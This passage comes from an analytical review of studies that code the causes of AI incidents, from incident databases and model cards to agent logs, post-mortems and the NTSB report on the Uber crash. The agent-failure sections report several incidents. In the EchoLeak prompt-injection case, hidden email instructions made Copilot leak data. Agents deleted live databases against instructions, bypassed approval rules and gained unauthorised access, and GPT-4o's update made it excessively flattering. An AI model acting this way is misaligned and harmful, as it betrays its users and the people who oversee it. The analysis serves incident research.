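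The case for education is weaker than the 60 per cent suggests. Education is most relevant to improper use, which accounts for 23 incidents, or fewer than 5 per cent. A fraudster who clones an executive's voice already understands the technology, although education might help the victim recognise the fraud. Li and colleagues cite a Canadian lawyer who said she had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, and education could well have helped her. But Pfefferkorn observes that lawyers keep filing invented citations despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The courses may still have some effect, since there might have been even more such filings without them. Awareness of hallucination was widespread among the 960 respondents to the 2026 survey, but many were unaware of developers' choices about data. For hallucination, at least, the remaining problem may be more that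 people don't check the output than that they don't know about it.

Besides non-technical measures, Li and colleagues recommend two that are largely technical: tracking where digital content comes from and detecting synthetic content. They think these could effectively reduce deepfake scams, fraud and extortion, which the study mostly codes as malicious use.

Li and colleagues call their analysis "strictly correlative" and say that incident reports generally do not let them infer what caused a harm. They changed some of their wording accordingly. The preprint, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), says in its conclusion that users and developers often "precipitated" the incidents, while the published version says that the incidents are often associated with failures due to users and developers. But recommending that one kind of measure come first is a causal claim,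 because it assumes that this measure would prevent more harm than the alternatives.

Li and colleagues suggest using their counts to decide where to do more rigorous studies, such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the steps of a process, how each could go wrong, and the causes and effects. The precaution that would have worked for the Colorado motion is fairly easy to identify, because Crabill eventually took it. Identifying precautions for the 198 incidents of malicious use would require establishing which tool each offender used and which safeguards its developer could have added. Public reports often lack the detail to show even whether the model was open or closed.

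## Studies that ask who was responsible and whether the risk was foreseen

Most of the codings described so far record what a system or its user did. A few studies instead examine the companies and public bodies behind the system, or whether developers foresaw the harm. These topics are closer to the question of whether somebody skipped a known precaution.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes an earlier scheme with one field for preventability and another for agency, coded as accidental, negligent, innocuous or malicious. "Negligent" is close to a process failure, although to apply it a coder would need evidence of what the organisation should have done. The larger studies that followed have no such field and address responsibility indirectly.

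### Organisational causes in 202 privacy and ethics incidents

Hadan and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, coded 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethics issues. Two researchers read AIAAIC's write-up of each incident, coded the same batches independently and met to settle disagreements. They could assign several causes to one incident. The paper does not report how often they agreed.

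| Group of causes | Incidents | Most common causes in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 (58%) | Lack of informed consent or transparency (81), legal non-compliance (32), poor business ethics (22) |
| Human | 69 (34%) | Abuse of AI tools (54), lack of trust in AI (6), over-trusting AI (5) |
| AI technical | 25 (12%) | Errors and malfunctions (21), possible bias (7) |
| Developer | 10 (5%) | Problematic functions built in on purpose (10) |
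| Governmental | 8 (4%) | Legal loopholes (5), swaying public opinion (3) |
| No cause given | 15 (7%) | |

Under the MIT codes, an AI is the cause of 71 per cent of AIID incidents, but technical causes appear in only 12 per cent of the incidents in the other sample. The two figures come from different samples and measure different things. When a company trains a model on its customers' photographs without asking them, for example, the model may work as intended, and the cause is the company's decision to use the photographs.

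Such decisions make up much of the organisational group, and many of them are neither capability gaps nor process failures, because nothing malfunctioned. The way the sample was chosen also makes them common. In their first download, Hadan and colleagues kept 210 of 622 AIAAIC reports because of their privacy or ethics labels, so the 58 per cent can't be applied to AI incidents in general.

Legal non-compliance is better evidence, because a law usually sets out a duty in advance, and an organisation that breaks it has often skipped a step that was known and available. For example, the Dutch regulator fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI for processing biometric data without a legal basis and for ignoring people's requests to see their data, which it could have answered without any research.

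But a company can also break the law because it doesn't know how to comply. One chatbot falsely accused a German journalist of serious crimes, apparently because he had spent years reporting on trials for such crimes. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. If nobody could make the chatbot reliably accurate about people, the legal breach would result from a capability gap, though the company could still be faulted for offering the product.

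The code closest to a process failure is "lack of AI fail-safe measures", which Hadan and colleagues applied to four incidents. In one, the US retailer Rite Aid used facial recognition without reasonable precautions, and innocent customers were accused of theft. This count is probably too low, as Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully see how organisations made decisions, and AI developers disclosed only six of the 202 incidents.

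Skipped checks also appear in incidents filed under other codes. At a Foodstuffs supermarket in New Zealand, facial recognition matched a Māori woman to a banned shoplifter. She showed staff three forms of photo identification, but they still told her to leave. Hadan and colleagues use the case to illustrate both possible bias and over-trusting AI. Whatever caused the mismatch, staff could have corrected it using her identification, which they disregarded.

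At the other extreme, some codes give the cause of a controversy in which nothing had failed. For example, more than 56,000 parents opposed South Korea's plan for AI textbooks and delayed it, and Hadan and colleagues coded the cause as "lack of trust".

### Workplace incidents and unwanted traits

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, go further and estimate how often developers may be responsible. Their idea is that workers want AI with certain traits for a given task, and that incidents follow when they get the opposite. A lawyer drafting a contract wants a practical system, for example, not an imaginative one. The study proceeds as follows:

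1. The language model GPT-5 picks out 286 of 1,256 AIID incidents as having occurred at work.
2. In a survey, 202 workers and 197 developers rate which traits an AI system should have for 171 job tasks, using 12 pairs of opposites such as practical and imaginative.
3. The model matches these tasks to the incidents. It finds 482 matches, spread over 214 incidents.
4. For each match, the model reads the press reports and answers two questions: did the system show an unwanted trait, and would the incident still have occurred without that trait? If the answers are yes and no, and the surveyed workers preferred the opposite trait, the match counts as a misalignment that caused the incident. This leaves 378 matches in 179 incidents.
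5. If the surveyed developers preferred the trait that workers did not want, the misalignment is attributed to developers. This applies to 293 matches.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues' main finding is that misalignment caused 83 per cent of workplace incidents (179 of 214). They also report that 73.6 per cent of misaligned tasks could be attributed to developers, but their published counts (293 of 378) give 77.5 per cent, and they do not explain the difference. The gap is small, but anyone quoting the figure should know about it.

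The study's design makes a high first figure likely. In step 3, the model kept a task only if it classified the AI's use in that task as the *main source* of the incident. This excluded incidents in which AI played a smaller part, along with those that involved none of the surveyed tasks, before anyone asked whether the AI's traits were to blame. These two groups made up 72 of the 286 workplace incidents. The 179 incidents are 63 per cent of all 286.

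One unwanted trait in one task is enough for an incident to qualify, so each incident also has many chances to do so. Suppose each of the 12 pairs had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a misalignment. The chance of at least one misalignment in a single task would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent, and the average incident has more than two tasks. Real traits overlap, so the true effect is smaller, but it still makes the figure of 83 per cent less striking.

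The most common problem, found in 58.8 per cent of misaligned matches, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. The prompt defines basic as "fast and simple even if less perfect" and precise as "highly skilled and precise". Almost any system that makes a mistake is less perfect than the worker needed, and a highly skilled one would have avoided almost any such incident. For these cases, the finding adds little to Hoffmann's code "AI failure", which already recorded that the AI made an error.

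### Can press reports and a survey show fault?

The question in step 4 is counterfactual, and news stories seldom contain the evidence to answer it. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as when a lawyer files cases that a chatbot invented. It is much less obvious for Amazon's Flex delivery programme, where software fired drivers mainly over punctuality and penalised them for traffic and bad weather. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute this partly to the system being "fast" when personnel staff wanted it to be "explainable". An explanation might have helped drivers appeal, but it would not have changed a rule that ignored traffic.

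The study reports high agreement on this step, with a kappa of 0.87 between two researchers and 0.90 between the model and the researchers' agreed view. But the researchers were reviewing answers the model had already given, which tends to raise agreement. They also relied on the same press reports as the model, so the agreement is evidence that they and the model read the reports similarly, not that the reports support a conclusion about a system that was never built.

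In the legal sector, the typical misalignment was an "imaginative" system, meaning one that made up references. A practical system would have prevented these incidents, but this leaves out the most important fact, that nobody knew how to build such a chatbot in 2023. The classification therefore presents a capability gap as a design choice.

The attribution to developers rests on even weaker evidence. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues write of traits that developers "deliberately designed", but their evidence is a survey of 197 US developers recruited online, who were not chosen for having built the systems in question. Such a survey can show that developers as a group tend to value speed more than workers do, but not what one company decided about one product. In a South African case, a legal team's urgent court filing contained precedents invented by a tool that had allegedly been trained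 on South African case law. The tool's developers presumably wanted accurate citations as much as the lawyers did.

The threshold is also low. The two groups count as misaligned if their average ratings differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale, so averages of 2.7 and 3.3 would qualify even though both groups would be nearly indifferent.

Where developers and workers wanted the same trait, the study attributes the incident to "other causes", which misclassifies some process failures. If the vendor of the hospital transcription tool had agreed with doctors that precision mattered most but skipped the routine noise test, the vendor would be at fault, yet the study would place the case among the 85 matches where developers may not be responsible. Those 85 could also include capability gaps. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues say that some systems lacked the necessary traits even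 though developers wanted them, and suggest that the limits of AI may be the reason.

The researchers found better evidence of fault by reading individual stories closely. An engineer at Amazon told a reporter that the benefits of Flex far outweighed the "collateral damage", which suggests that people inside the company knew about the harm and accepted it. In another incident, a bot made decisions about sending out technicians and its own automation team could not turn it off, even though an off switch is a well-known precaution. Such facts can support a finding of process failure, but they are available only when someone inside the company has talked.

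### Risks that developers had already written down

Researchers can also look for responsibility by checking whether the developer had warned of the problem. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe the models they share on the website Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks. About 85 per cent of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had left in the template's placeholder text. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copied from other cards.

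Rao and colleagues sorted these mentions into the MIT domains and compared them with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 AIID incidents.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
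| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content, which made up 44 per cent of their mentions but 27 per cent of incidents, and about technical failures and limits, which made up 37 per cent of mentions but 24 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts overlook malicious use and misinformation.

That may be right about what developers emphasise, but a small share does not show that they were unaware of misuse. Four per cent of 37,401 is still about 1,500 mentions. The percentages also depend on which cards other developers copied and on the kinds of model that people share on Hugging Face, which do not include whole products such as cars. Most importantly, the comparison uses only totals, without matching any incident to the card of the model involved or checking that the card came first. A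 developer may have added a warning because of an incident, in which case the warning does not show that the developer foresaw it.

Suppose a researcher made that match and found that the hospital tool's card had warned, a year before the overdose, that accuracy falls in noisy rooms. This would show that the vendor knew about the risk, but not whether a working remedy was available, which is the second fact in the three-fact test for process failures. People can foresee a failure because it is a familiar unsolved problem, which is why so many cards for language models warn of false statements. If coders treated every documented risk as preventable, the most candid developers would appear to have the most process failures.

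A warning can still matter in two ways. First, it bears on the decision to deploy. A hospital that knew a tool had a high error rate in noisy rooms and used it there anyway skipped a precaution. Second, the warning may name a precaution. Rao and colleagues quote cards advising that nobody should rely solely on a model for urgent medical decisions. A clinic that received this advice and let the model decide alone also skipped a precaution. Other warnings, such as "makes mistakes", are too vague to help.

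The absence of a warning shows even less, because a developer who left the template blank may have known about the problem or may never have tested for it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) avoids relying on documents. It interviews and surveys people who build on existing models, then codes 874 AIID incidents by the failures those developers had described. This shows more directly what developers worry about, but it also measures only their awareness of problems, not what they did about them.

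### How rarely companies explain themselves

The simplest source would be an account from the organisation involved, which usually knows what it tried. The AIID began tagging these accounts as responses in 2023. It defines a response as a public official statement from an entity allegedly responsible for the system, which may include what happened, why, and what will change.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked at what this had produced by March 2025. Of 962 incidents, 48 had at least one report tagged as a response, with 163 such reports in total. Only five met the definition. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, or comments that journalists had requested. Richards and colleagues judge that even the five official statements gave no information about what the company was learning or would do differently.

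That is slightly too harsh for a coder's purposes, because Microsoft had taken one precaution. After its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, the company explained that it had first run user studies, then widened the audience once it was comfortable with the results. A coder would need to know whether those studies included users who were trying to provoke the bot, and the explanation, as Richards and colleagues quote it, doesn't establish that.

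Comments given to journalists can also contain claims about precautions, but these come from a party with an interest in the answer. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could have tailored it to their own practice. If true, this would suggest a process failure by the hospital. It would also shift blame away from the developer, so a coder should look for confirmation before accepting it.

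Knowing which organisations were involved in an incident doesn't help much in getting an explanation. Richards and colleagues could identify both developer and deployer in 71.5 per cent of incidents. Incidents in which one organisation played both roles made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with responses. The organisations best placed to explain a failure therefore do not seem especially likely to do so, though this pattern is tentative because the sample of responses is small and the tagging was inconsistent.

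*When AI Fails, What's Next?* is broader and covers responses by anyone. It uses one media article for each of 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. A language model found classifiable actions in 6,893 of these entries. The resulting taxonomy extends an MIT list of ways to reduce AI risk with four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory actions, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial. In each database, between 77 and 81 per cent of the classified entries contain at least one of the added types.

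These labels describe what the press said people did or promised to do. They do not establish that a company carried out a promised fix, or that the fix worked. Because each entry relies on a single article, the taxonomy will also tend to miss later fixes. It could still help find incidents that merit closer study because a company reported a specific repair.

### Does a quick fix show that the fix was already known?

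If a company repairs a fault within two days, the repair probably did not require new research, so the method must have already existed. But the company may not have known about the fault, and a repair can be easy once someone has found the problem. Whether the company could have made the repair before anyone was hurt then depends on whether ordinary testing would have found the fault.

Hadan and colleagues found that developers took corrective action in 20 of their 202 incidents, and that the system was restricted or abandoned in 17. The difference between these fixes matters a lot, because switching a feature off is always possible and so shows almost nothing about whether anyone knew how to make it safe.

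An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of response matters. Suppose half of all incidents are process failures and half are capability gaps, and that a quick response of some kind follows 60 per cent of process failures and 30 per cent of capability gaps. An incident with a quick response then has a 67 per cent chance of being a process failure (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15)). Now count only repairs that stop the fault and leave the product running, and suppose these follow 40 per cent of process failures and 5 per cent of capability gaps. The chance rises to 89 per cent (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.025)). Nobody has measured the real rates, but a coder who uses fixes as evidence should at least separate repairs from withdrawals.

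Amazon's Ring cameras are a fairly clear case of process failure. Employees had unrestricted access to customers' videos, including recordings from bedrooms and bathrooms, although limiting which employees can open private files had long been a standard precaution. The company later tightened its internal handling of data, but this adds little to the judgement, which is based on what was already normal practice.

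OpenAI's voice model is harder to classify. During testing, GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI added a system to detect and block such output. The fix shows that OpenAI could address the fault once it knew of it, but isn't evidence of negligence, since the company's own testing found the problem.

In five of the incidents that Hadan and colleagues studied, developers tried to remove false information or correct a system's behaviour, but the problem came back. This suggests a capability gap, though a careless repair would look the same to an outsider.

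Repeated incidents are stronger evidence that a risk was foreseeable than the speed of the response is. Richards and colleagues describe how the Detroit police changed their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The new rules for officers did not depend on a better algorithm, so the department could probably have adopted them earlier, and it had good reason to once the first false arrest came to light.

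## Causes of agent and production failures found in logs and post-mortems

The organisation that runs an AI system usually has evidence that journalists never see. Its logs record what the system received and did, and after a serious failure its engineers may write a post-mortem, an account of what happened and why. A few recent studies use logs and post-mortems to code the causes of failures, mostly in AI agents and products that combine several AI components.

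### Three kinds of factor in an agent's failure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need to explain an agent's failure. It sorts possible causes into three groups and matches each group to the records that could reveal it.

| Group | What it covers | Most relevant records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
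| Contextual factors | The task as the user defined it, the available tools, and the information the agent found | User prompts, retrieved web pages and emails, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

"Cognitive error" describes faulty behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. The model's written reasoning can help with all three groups, though Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

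EchoLeak is a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot retrieves the email while helping its user with something else, follows the instructions and leaks private data. The user never has to click on anything in the email. Microsoft fixed the fault after researchers reported it.

Public information supports only a rough analysis. The system factor is that Copilot's scaffolding stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor is that Copilot could read email from strangers. The cognitive error is uncertain, since the model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out which, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.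 They would also need change logs to see what defences Microsoft had in place and what the patch altered.

These records would show what failed and whether Microsoft had applied its own defences. Deciding whether the cause was a capability gap might also require knowing whether anyone had a reliable defence against hidden instructions in 2025, which the records would not show.

The framework also has no category for management decisions. Ezell and colleagues drew on a four-level aviation scheme, but their three groups include no counterpart to two of its levels, organisational influences and unsafe supervision. A manager's decision to skip a test would appear only through its effect on the system's design. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) urges insurers to seek incident reports that cover all three groups, and adds that aviation investigators almost always also study the organisational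 decisions behind a technical failure.

### What logs can and cannot settle

A log may rule out some causes of a failure without identifying the right one. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that produces a report with incorrect information. The agent's log rules out hallucination and manipulated web pages, which leaves a poisoned knowledge base as the suspected cause. The analyst has to examine the application's source code to trace the fault further.

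Investigators increasingly use language models to read long logs. According to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), these models tend to settle on a plausible-looking failure before they have explored all the evidence.

The evidence may also disappear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that incident reports include everything in the agent's context, how much autonomy it was designed to have, and how much it had at the time. But manipulated context may not survive the incident. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Some laws now require companies to keep or report such data, as the next section explains.

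Even with complete access to the records, a developer may not be able to determine what caused a failure. OpenAI had all the records when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, but it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

### 150 incidents with documented root causes

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) coded 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that answers from them. Of these, 97 came from public post-mortems and issue trackers from 12 open-source projects, and 53 came from anonymised company reports. Each incident had a documented root-cause analysis and had affected users or triggered an alert to the on-call engineer.

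Paul and Nandy sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes. Their published percentages give these counts for the five most common:

| Failure mode | Incidents | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Index drift or stale embeddings | 16 | The search index no longer matches the current model or data |
| Hallucination under noisy context | 12 | The model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Query–document distribution shift | 11 | Users' questions and the stored documents grow apart |
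| Timeout cascade | 10 | One slow tool holds up the rest of the system |
| Infinite retry or loop deadlock | 9 | The system repeats a failing step or gets stuck |

Some of the underlying accounts identify a missing safeguard, though none of these labels do. In one incident, a system retried a failed step all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges. Its retry logic lacked exponential backoff (waiting longer after each failed attempt). Paul and Nandy elsewhere describe retries with backoff as common practice, so leaving it out was a process failure.

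Standard remedies also exist for some of the other modes. A circuit breaker, which stops the system from calling a component that keeps failing, can contain a timeout cascade, and software engineers used circuit breakers long before these incidents. Eight incidents arose when one component misread another's data, and declaring and checking data types prevents many such errors. Timeout cascades, misread data and retry loops together account for 27 incidents, or 18 per cent.

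That figure is not an estimate of the share of process failures, because Paul and Nandy do not report which of the 27 systems lacked the remedy, and some of the other 123 incidents may also have involved skipped precautions. In one case of index drift, a scheduled job began indexing documents with a new model while the system kept processing users' questions with the old one. For nine days, the system gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents. Checking that the two models match requires no new research, but it is unclear from the published account whether the company had such a check.

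Unlike the codings of press reports, the study measures how well remedies work. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components, deliberately introduced faults, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each remedy. With circuit breakers, a failure reached an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8. Checks on the quality of outputs passing between components caught 73 per cent of silent degradation, in which a system keeps running but gives worse answers. A coder could use such figures to decide whether a remedy counts as reliable, and 73 per cent would meet a lenient threshold but not a strict one. However, the figures come from a single test system.

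The two researchers coded independently at first, but the reported kappa of 0.84 measures their agreement after two rounds of reconciling differences. It shows that they could reach a shared reading, but is little guide to how often two new coders would agree. They also excluded organisational failures, including missing runbooks (written instructions for handling known faults), so the root-cause reports may well contain facts about precautions that the coding did not use.

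A documented cause can also be wrong. In another incident, a confidence threshold reportedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when passed between Python and TypeScript programs, causing an exact equality test to fail. Both languages normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format in which these two values are identical. The published figure may contain an extra zero, or the system may have compared the values as text. A coder who accepted the explanation as written would record a cause that could not have produced the failure.

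### One operator's post-mortems

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 failures from eight weeks of running a personal-assistant agent. All of them went on for some time while the automated checks reported no problems. Each post-mortem had to identify a trigger that set off the failure, an amplifier that spread it, and a concealer, meaning whatever was absent that would have revealed it. The concealer field comes close to recording which safeguard was missing, but it concerns detection rather than prevention.

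In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where the agent expected news. The language model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user. The post-mortem traces the false analysis to the logging bug, though someone who saw only the message would probably code it as hallucination. Wu changed the software to keep error messages out of the model's input, which took only ordinary engineering, unlike stopping a model from ever inventing things.

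Wu's largest class, with eight incidents, combines skipped deployment or registration steps with failures of diagnostic tools. A skipped step is usually a process failure, but a diagnostic tool can mislead its operator for reasons nobody foresaw. Wu also found 67 automated checks that had been running on empty text for months, though a record of the system's safeguards would have listed all 67 as present.

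The post-mortems also illustrate the risk of hindsight. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that existing governance checks had prevented none of them, but that checks written afterwards could stop 87 per cent of them from recurring.

### Agent incidents coded from public sources

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to record details that general databases leave out. Every record needs a source and a supporting quotation. The required fields cover the agent's role in the event, its autonomy, the tools it could use, what started the event, and what happened to any guardrail. The curator enters "unknown" when the sources don't give an answer, so a news report that doesn't mention a guardrail isn't treated as proof that none existed.

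The September 2026 version holds 487 records, of which 184 (38 per cent) involve realised harm. This share mostly reflects how events came to light:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

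EchoLeak is classed as having no realised harm because nobody documented any customer losses. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the share of records with realised harm rises from 8 per cent for simple assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute this rise to autonomy, because the more autonomous systems also had a larger share of records from real use and a smaller share from research.

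The most important result for the question of skipped precautions is that the sources for 390 of the 487 records (80 per cent) contain nothing about how controls performed. Kumar and colleagues therefore left control performance out of their quantitative analysis. Their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also uses public information, coding 695 incidents selected from AIAAIC and the AIID for 12 ways the interaction between a person and an agent broke down. An incident could have several codes. The most common were boundary violation, where the agent did more than the user had asked (261 incidents), and unclear provenance, where users could not tell where information came from (224). Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and obtained kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes, which is stronger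 evidence of agreement than Paul and Nandy's figure.

The codes describe what users could see, stop or undo, so they suggest that controls were missing. For example, "No timely intervention" covers 60 incidents, 54 of which involved highly autonomous agents. But the researchers note that neither source database records whether a human checkpoint existed, and their own codes do not record whether a suitable one was available.

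Accounts of individual incidents sometimes fill this gap. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the usual two-person approval and caused an outage of about 13 hours. This was a process failure, because the approval rule was a known precaution that Amazon had applied badly. At the company PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the main database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains, but that could also delete data, which was not advertised. Restricting what a token can do is a standard precaution, but only the service that designed the token may have been able to take it. The code for the incident, "no timely intervention", does not separate PocketOS's role from that of the service.

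### Rebuilding an incident to test its cause

Researchers without access to a company's logs can still test an explanation for an incident by experiment. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, first checked 253 agent incidents against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, date or model name, and found two that were contradicted by their sources. The headline of one attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the cause was human error.

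They then built offline replicas of 96 incidents, each in two versions: one with the hazard that caused the failure, according to the incident report, and a control that differed only in lacking that hazard. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. According to the report, this happened because development work shared a database with the live site. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions in a replica with a shared database, but in none of 15 sessions when tests had a separate temporary database.

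The control version shows that separating the test and live databases would probably have prevented the loss. Keeping them apart was standard practice well before 2025, so the shared database was a process failure. The agent also didn't follow its instructions. This separate contributing factor looks more like a capability gap, because developers had no reliable way to make a model follow every instruction in its prompt.

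Across all the replicas, five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent without it. This is good evidence that the hazards blamed in the reports can cause such harm. It is weaker evidence about the original events, because the models are newer and Wang and colleagues had to fill in details that the reports omitted. Where a report named several causes, the researchers labelled the one closest to the agent's decision, which tends to leave out earlier management choices.

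### Who writes the account, and which failures get one

The organisation responsible for a failure usually writes the post-mortem. It has the best evidence but also reasons to prefer some explanations. Calling a failure unforeseeable may reduce liability, while blaming a small, already fixed bug may reassure customers. Ezell and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to share their findings, and that outsiders cannot usually check them.

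The factor that an account of an incident puts first can affect who is held responsible. After OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face during a test, many people described the agents as having "gone rogue". Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects that this description treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the test conditions.

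The samples are not random either. Paul and Nandy's 53 company incidents come from a small number of organisations, and their open-source incidents are skewed towards two popular frameworks. Requiring a documented root cause adds another bias, because engineers probably find familiar faults easier to explain. Suppose a company has 50 process failures and 50 capability gaps, and its engineers can explain 90 per cent of the process failures but only 30 per cent of the capability gaps. Process failures would then make up 45 of the 60 documented incidents, or 75 per cent, although they were only 50 per cent of all failures. Wu's sample is similarly limited because it cannot include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

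Some of the agreement figures are also less impressive than they look. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 50 incidents into six classes and reports perfect agreement with a second annotator (kappa = 1.00), but they compared only 20 incidents. Two coders who disagree on 14 per cent of such incidents in the long run would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of agreeing on all 20. Given the agreement expected by chance that Bajaj reports, that disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82.

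The perfect score also doesn't cover Bajaj's "operational" class, the one most relevant to process failures, because the second annotator saw no incidents from it. The class includes missing alerts, missing runbooks and skipped tests before release. All six of its incidents are synthetic composites of anonymised company failures, and only 36 of the 50 incidents overall are real.

Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of invisible failure resembles the one between capability gaps and process failures. A failure is "structurally" invisible if no measurement of the system's available signals could have revealed it, and "incidentally" invisible if a suitable monitor was possible but nobody had installed it. Bajaj judges most of the deployed failures in three of the classes to be incidentally invisible but gives no count, and the agreement test did not cover this judgement.

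The two distinctions also do not match in Bajaj's main example, a bug in a widely used library for training language models. Bajaj calls the bug structural because no measurement taken during training could have exposed it. But a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification, an ordinary precaution that the developers could have taken before releasing the code.

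## Official investigations and mandatory incident reports

Official investigators can obtain many of the records behind a company's post-mortem without relying on the company's account. They can also interview managers and read internal policies, which usually reveal more about skipped precautions than a system's logs do. The 2018 Arizona crash that Hoffmann and Frase counted as an AI harm is a good case for comparison, because federal investigators studied it at length and it also has a coded entry in the AIID.

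### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Twenty months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data the car recorded.

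The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
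| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian long enough to track their movement.

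By the time the software detected the emergency, avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g). In such emergencies, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. It could not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

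The one-second delay probably did not decide the outcome on its own. Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase its braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph. The earlier errors used up more than four seconds, and for most of that time much gentler braking would have been enough.

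### Precautions that Uber had or could have had

The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but the system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

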